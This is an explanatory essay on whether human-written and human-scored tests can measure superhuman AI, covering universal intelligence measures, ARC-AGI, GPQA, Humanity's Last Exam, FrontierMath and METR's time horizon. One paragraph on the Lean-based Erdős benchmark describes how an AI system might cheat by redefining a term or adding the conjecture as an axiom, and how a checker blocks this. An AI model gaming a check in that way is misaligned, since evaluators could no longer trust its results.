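# Can tests designed and scored by humans measure superhuman intelligence?

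## Where humans enter a test, and definitions of intelligence that leave them out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with one another and with people. In most benchmarks, people write the tasks and supply the answer key, the answers they treat as correct. Many benchmarks also report a human baseline, the score or time of people who attempt the same tasks. An AI system is superhuman at a task when it performs clearly better than the best human experts, as chess programs began to do in the 2000s, and generally superhuman when it does so across nearly all tasks. As AI systems become superhuman at more tasks, tests that people design and score may no longer be able to measure them, and some researchers have looked for definitions of intelligence that do not depend on people.

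### Four jobs in a test

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, the policy researcher David Manheim imagines someone in 1970 who wants to track the progress of chess programs. Mac Hack VI, a program of that time, played decently but could not compete with grandmasters, so grandmasters could have graded its moves or checked whether it found the best move in a given position. Manheim thinks this would have worked for decades. By the late 1990s it would have begun to fail, because the moves that grandmasters prefer are not always the moves that win. Ten years later every serious engine played better than the grandmasters, so their grades would have been meaningless. Chess programmers avoided this problem by having engines play each other and ranking them by results.

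Any test involves four jobs: setting the task, knowing the answer, judging the work and choosing the scoring scale. People do all four when grandmasters grade moves. In a match between two engines, the rules of chess define the task and determine the winner, nobody needs to know the best move, and the scale is based on wins and losses.

Human ability can limit each job in a test separately, as Manheim's other cases happen to show. Self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, and counting accidents requires no expert judge. But the cars keep to speed limits made for people, so the task itself prevents anyone from learning whether they would stay safe at much higher speeds. A system that finds a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one will lose marks, because doctors wrote the answer key. If it prescribes a treatment that doctors consider wrong, they will reject the advice,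 so nobody will see the outcome that might have proved it right. In contest mathematics the answers are sound, but the best people and the best systems both get full marks, so the scores can't show any difference between them.

These are more thought experiments than findings, and Manheim grants that competition and mathematical proof avoid the problem. In the cancer case, someone could also solve it by checking a year later which patients fell ill, though he doubts anyone would bother.

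### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two computer scientists who later worked at Google DeepMind, had already proposed a measure in which people do none of the four jobs. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is anything that receives observations and rewards and then chooses an action, such as a program or a person pressing keys. The environment, μ, is whatever returns a new observation and a reward after each action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, but with biased coins an agent that notices the bias will do better. V(π, μ) is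 the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter include only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1. Σ adds up the results over all such environments that a computer could simulate.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter argue that an intelligent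 agent should favor simple patterns, and that the measure should on average reward it for doing so.

The formula has no ceiling at human level. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the action with the highest expected reward. But the weights make the scores of capable systems differ very little. Suppose there were only two tasks, one of complexity 3 with a weight of 2^(−3) = 0.125, and one of complexity 10 with a weight of 2^(−10), or about 0.001. An agent that is perfect at the simpler task and earns nothing at the other would score 0.125, and mastering the harder task as well would raise its score to only about 0.126, an increase of less than one per cent. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, has very low universal intelligence for the same reason, because chess carries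 little weight and Deep Blue could do nothing else.

Legg and Hutter point out that complexity is different from difficulty. An environment with an intricate structure is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does, and a few lines of code can specify a hard task, such as factoring an enormous number. The formula therefore gives little weight to tasks that need long descriptions, whether or not they are hard. These probably include most of what experts do for a living.

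A more basic obstacle is that no program can compute K for every object. Legg and Hutter therefore call their formula a definition, not a practical test, though they suggest approximating it by running the agent in environments that are randomly generated programs. Legg and Veness (2011) pursued this approach in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and conceded that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward".

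The length of a program also depends on the language. Kolmogorov complexity is defined relative to a reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run, and changing the machine alters K by at most the length of a translator between the two. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an unrestricted choice can matter a great deal. For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. On this machine, a very short program produces an environment that behaves normally as long as the player acts exactly as that agent would, and gives zero reward forever after any deviation. A similar construction can bring AIXI's score close to zero.

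Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but nobody has found an agreed way to say which machines are natural, and they conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also criticizes the weighting in *Universal Intelligence*. It supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. People therefore still have to set the scale. Their choice of reference machine is arbitrary, but unlike the grandmasters' role, it does not require them to be as capable as the agent.

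### Difficulty without a human population

José Hernández-Orallo of the Technical University of Valencia and David Dowe of Monash University tried to build tests from these ideas that a machine or a person could take. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) gives a reason they distrusted existing tests. A student program from 2003, with about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. Nobody thought the program was intelligent. It looked for arithmetic progressions, Fibonacci sequences and a few other standard patterns.

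They argue that IQ tests go wrong here because psychologists judge an item's difficulty by how few people solve it. Machines have no normal population to use instead. A programmer can write a machine that fails every easy item and solves every hard one, so an average over machines would mean nothing, and difficulty has to be defined by the task itself.

Hernández-Orallo had tried this in the 1990s with the C-test, in which a computer generates sequences for the examinee to continue. An item's complexity is roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates the sequence. The same program also produces the next term, so the correct answer is known without anyone having to solve the item. The published test used complexities from 7 to 14, because items below 7 looked trivial and items above 14 were very hard for the people who designed it. This upper limit suited human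 examinees, though the generator could have produced more complex items. People's C-test results correlated strongly with their IQ scores, which was evidence in the test's favor. Later, the student program did slightly better than people on the C-test too.

The two researchers concluded that sequences were too narrow and moved to interactive worlds, as Legg and Hutter had. In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed an "anytime" test in *Measuring universal intelligence*. The Conversation's *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who's the smartest?* explains that the examinee passes through a series of environments, each chosen according to its earlier scores, and that the examiner may stop whenever time runs out. An examinee that succeeds meets harder environments until it starts to fail, so the test has no top mark. Its natural result is a curve of performance against difficulty, showing where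 the performance of an animal, a person or a program starts to decline. Hernández-Orallo (2017) gathered this work in *The Measure of All Minds* under the name "universal psychometrics", which treats humans as one of many kinds of examinee.

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried out a simplified, non-adaptive version. They compared 20 people from a university department with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. Each exercise took place in a set of three to nine connected cells. Two computer-controlled figures, Good and Evil, moved through the cells in a repeating pattern, and Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited while Evil left negative ones. The examinee had to work out which figure was which and use the pattern to collect rewards. A full test had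 seven exercises and 350 moves in total. To approximate the Kolmogorov complexity of each pattern, the researchers compressed it with an ordinary compression program and measured the length of the result.

People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259 on a scale from −1 to 1, where random play averages 0, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rewards fell as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.257 for people and −0.444 for the algorithm, so a difficulty measure based only on the task loosely tracked how hard it was for both.

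Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was not general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as university staff. The sample was small, and some details had favoured the algorithm, whose settings they had tuned on environments of this kind. But they mainly blamed the universal distribution, Legg and Hutter's weighting by simplicity, which fills a test with very simple patterns and leaves out social interaction and the gradual build-up of knowledge. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), a longer report in Spanish, gives the same explanation. The researchers' reasoning is sensible, but it shows that the test still depended on people, which its design was supposed to avoid. They knew the test was wrong because they already knew that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. If two systems both exceeded human ability, nobody would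 already know which was more intelligent, so nobody could check the result in this way.

The group's later work explicitly gives people a role again. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues introduce 18 scales for the demands a question makes on whoever answers it. Each scale starts at zero and has no upper limit. Written rubrics, which people can understand and apply to any question, set its level on each scale, and a statistical model uses these levels to predict whether an AI system will succeed on new questions. Difficulty is still a property of the question and does not depend on how many people solve it. But the scales are useful above human level only if someone can write questions at those levels and judge how demanding they are.

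### Skill, learning and the ARC-AGI puzzles

Universal psychometrics changes who sets the tasks and where difficulty comes from, whereas the AI researcher François Chollet objected to what tests measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that benchmarks record skill at particular tasks, and that developers can raise a system's skill with training data or built-in knowledge without making it any better at learning something new. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking account of what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the test differs from the practice. By this definition, if two systems play a game equally well, the one that learned it in ten games is more intelligent than the one that needed ten million, other things being equal. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes him calling intelligence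 a process and skill "the output of that process".

Legg and Hutter had deliberately left efficiency out of their definition. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as people do, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. Their disagreement with Chollet is narrower than it looks, because the rat example concerns computing resources, while Chollet's main concern is experience. An agent that learns slowly from experience also collects less reward under the Legg–Hutter formula.

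Chollet published his definition with a benchmark that is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The tasks need no language or schooling, only notions such as objects and basic geometry. People take about 30 seconds per task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The winning program of 2020 solved about 20% of the hidden tasks, and the best competition entry of 2024 solved 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with tasks that take people about five minutes each, and the best competition entry that year scored 24%.

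The later history of these two versions supports Chollet's warning, but it also counts against his own benchmark. The foundation believes that leading models have in effect trained on huge numbers of ARC-like tasks, perhaps without their developers intending it. A model can invent such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning, millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's correct number-to-colour mapping, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the mapping.

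ARC-AGI-3, the current version, was released in March 2026 and consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and gets no instructions, not even the aim of the game. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they took. The human baseline is the number of actions taken by someone at or near the middle of this ranking, such as the third of five. To score an AI system on the level, the foundation divides this baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. At release, the best result was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 at 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 at 0.10%.

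An experiment in *ARC-AGI-3* shows how easily people can supply a skill that the model lacks. Researchers studied three of the public games, then wrote a harness, a program around the model that guides how it plays. Opus 4.6's score with the harness rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore excludes such harnesses from its official ranking.

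Tasks chosen because people can solve them leave very little room to measure ability above human level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished, so games beyond human reach were excluded before any AI system played. A system could still show superhuman efficiency by finishing in fewer moves than people need, but the scoring rule removes nearly all of that margin by capping the credit for a level at 115% of the human baseline and the total at 100%. A system that matches the baseline on every level and a system that needs half as many moves both score 100%. The foundation caps the credit because a single exploit that finishes a 20-move level in 2 moves would otherwise distort the average. Even without the cap, the scale would end at the shortest possible solution. These limits are deliberate, because the series is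 meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people.

Even below that ceiling, *ARC-AGI-3* may not measure general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that the ARC benchmarks instead measure aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle.

### The case against human anchoring, and the missing benchmark

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject human ability as the standard for intelligence. They argue that people specialize in what evolution required of them, and seem general to themselves because they cannot see what they are unable to do. They consider humans bad at chess, because a program that easily beats Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player in history, is not especially hard to write. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind,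 and Elon Musk have replied that this argument confuses general with universal intelligence, since a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough time, memory or data to do so.

They consider Chollet's definition inconsistent, because he himself calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense, and Legg and Hutter's unachievable, because no system with finite resources can do well at everything computable. They would instead measure how quickly a system adapts to new and important tasks, including tasks that people cannot perform. This improves on *ARC-AGI-3* in one respect, because speed of adaptation has no human ceiling. But somebody must still decide which tasks are important and recognise success at them. The Carlsen example is persuasive because the rules of chess determine who wins without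 human judgement, whereas recognising success in Manheim's medical cases still requires it.

Nineteen years after *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter returned to their measure in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report they wrote with twelve colleagues. The report uses the Legg–Hutter score to explain what it means for one system to be more generally intelligent than another, and states that this use "is not literal". It describes artificial superintelligence more roughly, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The report acknowledges that this would be unworkable as a benchmark, because each comparison would take too long and occupy too many people.

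They call designing a finite, practical benchmark of general superhuman intelligence "an unsolved open problem", though they consider single abilities, such as chess, easier to test. They list several candidates, including contests between AI systems, AI systems that write tests to tell other systems apart, and indirect signs such as economic productivity. The closest descendant of the Legg–Hutter idea is SuperARC, which generates tasks at chosen levels of Kolmogorov complexity, so their difficulty need not be capped at human ability. Another option is to set an open-ended goal such as scientific progress, which a system would need general ability to advance, but results would be rare and the measurements slow and noisy.

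## Exams written by experts and scales of human working time

Until someone builds such a benchmark, researchers track the strongest AI systems mainly with exams written by experts and scales based on how long tasks take people. Both methods depend on people, since someone has to know the exam answers and someone has to be able to finish the timed tasks.

### GPQA

In 2023, David Rein of New York University and his colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They paid people who had a doctorate or were working toward one to write questions in their own specialty. A second specialist in the same field answered each question and suggested corrections. The writer then revised the question, and a third specialist answered the new version. Finally, three people with similar training in a different field tried the question. They could search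 the web but not ask an AI system, and they spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

The specialists got 65% right, or 74% excluding answers they later recognized as their own clear mistakes. The outsiders got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. The best set-up of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, got 39%. Researchers now mostly use the "Diamond" subset, 198 questions that the checking specialists generally got right and most outsiders got wrong. In November 2025, Google reported a score of about 92% on this subset for Gemini 3 Pro. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, no longer considers high GPQA scores a strong signal of progress.

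The specialists' agreement is evidence that an answer is right, and the outsiders' failure is evidence that people can't simply look it up. A system can beat the human baseline because each writer chose a question from the small area they knew best, and even colleagues in the field often missed it. A score of 92% therefore shows that a model answers such questions better than most specialists, but it can't show that the model knows more than the writers did, since a model that corrected a mistake in the answer key would lose the mark. On the Diamond subset, only about 16 questions separate 92% from full marks, and a few wrong answers in the key for those questions would matter more than the difference between two leading models.

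### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, an older, easier exam covering many subjects, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI responded with Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions competed for $500,000 in prizes.

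Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) submitted questions with answers. Several leading models tried each question first, and human reviewers saw it only if the models failed. The models failed on about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempted submissions, and reviewers then selected the final exam from those 13,000.

OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%, the best result on the full exam at the time. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The starting score was low partly because the makers had removed questions that the models of 2024 could answer. Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a system can do research.

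FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions in July 2025 using human experts and an AI agent that searches the literature. It concluded that published research directly contradicted 29 ± 3.7% of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, which each lasted a fraction of a second, and they predict it would be a solid. FutureHouse partly blamed the review process, which did not require reviewers to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The exam's makers ran their own expert check on biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated a disagreement rate of about 18%. If 18% of the answers in a subject are wrong, a system that is always right scores 82%, and a system can score higher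 only by giving some of the same wrong answers.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, several models made eight attempts each, and a second group of experts decided. The audit passed 668 items unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 undecided, usually because the experts disagreed or nobody available knew enough. A repair could be as small as adding a missing assumption or correcting a misprinted symbol, so more than 668 of the original answers may have been right.

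Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or answer had been wrong. Some of that gain may be circular, because the models' own answers helped the auditors find and fix the errors. But Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or answer key, which suggests that a model's answers can help check the exam. The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

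### Why the filter collects wrong answers

Careless reviewing is only part of the explanation. Any filter that keeps the questions models fail will also keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them, or 5%, have wrong keys. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 sound questions survive. All 50 faulty ones survive too, so 50 of the 240 questions that remain, about 21%, are wrong. If the models improve and solve 95% of the sound questions, only about 48 of those survive, and about 51% of the remaining questions are wrong. In general, if a share e of the submissions is faulty and the models solve a share s of the sound ones, the faulty share after filtering is

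e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

As s approaches 1, this also approaches 1, however small e is. This happens because better models remove the sound questions and leave the mistakes, even though the contributors in this example are no more careless than before.

The numbers for HLE fit this pattern. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and all of these reached the reviewers, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions reviewed, or 27%. This estimate is rough, because some attempts were probably revisions of the same question, and a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the writer. But it shows that error rates of 18% or 29% can occur without contributors being unusually careless.

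GPQA also selects for errors, because its outsiders appear to fail every question with a wrong answer key. To guard against this, other specialists have to reach the same answer independently. This works only while such specialists exist. If only one person in the world can answer a question, nobody can tell whether the answer key is right, unless the answer is easy to check once found.

### FrontierMath and saturation

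Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 with about 300 original mathematics problems in what became Tiers 1 to 3, ranging from advanced undergraduate to early-career research level. In 2025 it added Tier 4, about 50 research-level problems that might take a specialist weeks. Each answer is a number or another definite mathematical object that is hard to guess. A program compares it with the key, so grading needs no expert, but a mathematician still has to solve each problem first to produce the key. When Epoch AI had second reviewers check a random sample, about one problem in twenty needed correction.

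Leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems at launch. Epoch AI had shown some of the hardest to Fields medalists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers. Tao expected AI to need at least several years to solve them, and Gowers thought solving even one was well beyond the systems of the time.

It took less than two years. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 98% on a second version of Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the score as 97.6%. The model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, up from a best score of 0.50% in March. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, but the model also ranked first in mathematics in Epoch AI's own measurements.

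Tier 4 has a few dozen problems, so a model that scores 98% missed about one, and a better model can barely score higher. This is saturation, when the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated. Older benchmarks were more often saturated, and keeping the questions secret did not make saturation less likely. Benchmarks put together by experts took longer to saturate than crowdsourced ones, which supports the effort behind GPQA and HLE, though that effort delayed their saturation by only a few years.

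Epoch AI combines many exams into its Capabilities Index, which is meant to stay useful longer than any single exam. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the index gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. The index has no fixed maximum, but it can separate two systems only if at least one of its benchmarks still does. Another weakness is that its points have no meaning outside the index. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), contrasts such points with a scale in hours and minutes.

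### METR's time horizon

That scale comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the working time a human needs to complete it.

METR starts with a set of tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each of which a program can score automatically. The version it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks. METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two.) METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of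 Frontier AI Models* explains that the AI system then gets six independent runs at every task. Each run counts as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the system takes.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the system succeeds and t is the human time for the task. A more capable system has a higher α, and β describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). For example, if α is 6, β is 1 and t is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The predicted success rate is then about 73% on tasks of 32 minutes and 27% on tasks of 128 minutes.

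OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR (2026) estimates 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). It also puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with about seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

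### What an hour on the scale means

A horizon of twelve hours refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the system works alone. The system is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it can do. An employer still couldn't hand over every job that takes a person less than twelve hours, because the system would fail nearly half the time on the longest of these jobs and less often on shorter ones. The people METR timed were also new to each task, like freelancers in their first week, and somebody who knew the project would have been quicker.

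METR warns that horizons differ between kinds of work. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those for software tasks, but horizons for tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking are 40 to 100 times shorter. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, although price should be a fair proxy for an engineer's hours. The METR author who reports this still doesn't know why.

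Even within METR's own tasks, human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and refitted the data for 26 AI systems. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's objection that IQ tests take an item's difficulty from a human population also applies to METR's scale.

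The choice of tasks also matters. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, though none of the models had changed (METR, 2026). The trend is more robust than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with various assumptions about how long the tasks take people. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28–47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

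It is more doubtful that the trend describes ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with data OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models, including those two, real tasks from its own staff, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. METR's November update also included work that requires judgment, and its researchers did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). People can still see that the systems fall short on this kind of work, so the limits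 of human graders are not yet the problem.

### Where the time scale ends

The confidence intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 extend much further upward than downward because the models failed too few tasks. METR estimates the 50% point from the task lengths at which a system starts to fail, so a system that passes nearly every task provides little evidence of where that point is.

METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from its tasks, with repetition, and refitting the curve to each. Suppose a system fails only 5 of 228 tasks, all of them long. In a simple version of the procedure, about 4% of the samples will contain at most one of those failures. The curve fitted to such a sample hardly bends down and crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. The highest 2.5% of the results set the upper end of a 95% interval, so these samples alone determine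 it. If the system passes every task, a higher α always fits the data better, so the formula has no finite solution.

The suite had no task longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026), so the upper figure of 66 hours for Opus 4.6 was an extrapolation to more than twice that length. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

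Longer tasks restore the upper bound, and the November update added some, but someone has to determine how long they take people. METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the 228 tasks, including most of the longer ones, and used an expert's estimate instead. Paying several professionals to spend a month each on the same task is expensive, and some of them will fail. The requirements also grow quickly at higher levels of reliability. To measure a 99% horizon, METR estimates that it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no system could pass more than 98%, and every system's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

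For a task that no person can finish, t does not exist. An expert can guess that it would take a century, but nobody can check the guess, and for an unsolved mathematical problem even the expert has no basis for one. METR's author accepts that there is a good argument that an artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon. If a system succeeds at least half the time on everything people can do, however long it takes them, its curve never crosses 50%. A second system that could also solve problems beyond any human team would have the same infinite time horizon. The scale would also miss superior speed and quality, since METR does not count how fast a system works and gives a barely adequate program the same pass as an excellent one.

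## Scoring by proof checkers, opponents and events

METR's scale has no place for a task that no person can finish, but a benchmark can include one if a correct answer is easy to recognize. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) describes the usual reasoning benchmark as text-only, easy to grade and made up of tasks that experts can do in several hours, and treats this design as obsolete. One of its four suggestions is to set problems that people have tried and failed to solve, provided that a program can check any solution. Opponents can also grade work without an answer key, as in matches between chess engines. So can future events, because whether it rains tomorrow doesn't depend on who made the forecast.

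### Hard to solve, easy to check

Epoch AI's proposal relies on the generator–verifier gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a solution and checking one. Factoring is the standard example. Anyone can confirm on paper that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those two factors takes trial and error, and the gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on one processor core. A laptop can check the answer by multiplying the two factors, which takes far less than a second.

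Epoch AI built a benchmark on this gap, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which began in early 2026 with 14 unsolved problems and had 50 by the end of July. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program written to check solutions to that problem alone. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, so trying them all is hopeless. A program can check a proposed grid by comparing each pair of rows, which takes only 222,778 quick comparisons.

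According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement, the mathematicians who contributed the first problems guessed how long the person best placed to solve each one would need for a 50% chance of success. Their guesses ranged from a few weeks to ten years, though they warned that these might be no better than noise.

The first AI solution came in March 2026, when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem that Will Brian and Paul Larson had posed in 2019 and had failed to solve. The problem was to find large hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points, that avoid a certain pattern. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could also solve it at least some of the time. In July, Epoch AI dropped the problem from the benchmark after deciding in hindsight that it was not notable enough.

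By September, Epoch AI had provisionally marked the Hadamard matrix as solved by AI, crediting three people and Claude. A team had also found a polynomial that mathematicians had sought without success, one with a particular symmetry group called M23. A verifier can confirm that the polynomial is right, but not who had the idea. Epoch AI first counted it as a human solution, because one member of the team said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning. It has since added a label for joint work.

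Epoch AI gives no percentage scores on this benchmark. It retires each solved problem because the solution is published and a later model could look it up. The benchmark can therefore show that AI has solved a problem of a given importance, but it cannot rank two models. The highest possible result is also unknown, because a verifier can recognize an object with the right properties but cannot confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution the verifier could accept.

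### Erdős problems in Lean

Most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, which no custom verifier can check. For these problems, researchers use a proof checker, a program that confirms that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the earlier ones by fixed logical rules. In Lean, the most widely used proof checker, a small program called the kernel does this.

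In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) used Lean to build a benchmark from the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs these questions, picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He chose only conjectures whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The AI system has to prove the conjecture or its negation, so the task is fair even if the conjecture is false.

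A system could try to cheat by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or by adding the conjecture as an axiom. To prevent this, a program called Comparator accepts a proof only if it proves the exact statement in Epoch AI's own copy, uses only Lean's three standard axioms and passes a full check by Lean's kernel.

Each model had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, the model that scored 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, solved two. Two older OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's Claude Fable models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five, including a question that Erdős asked in 1931. People and AI systems had solved 17 between them by late October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) results page, many of them in one large release of proofs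 by OpenAI.

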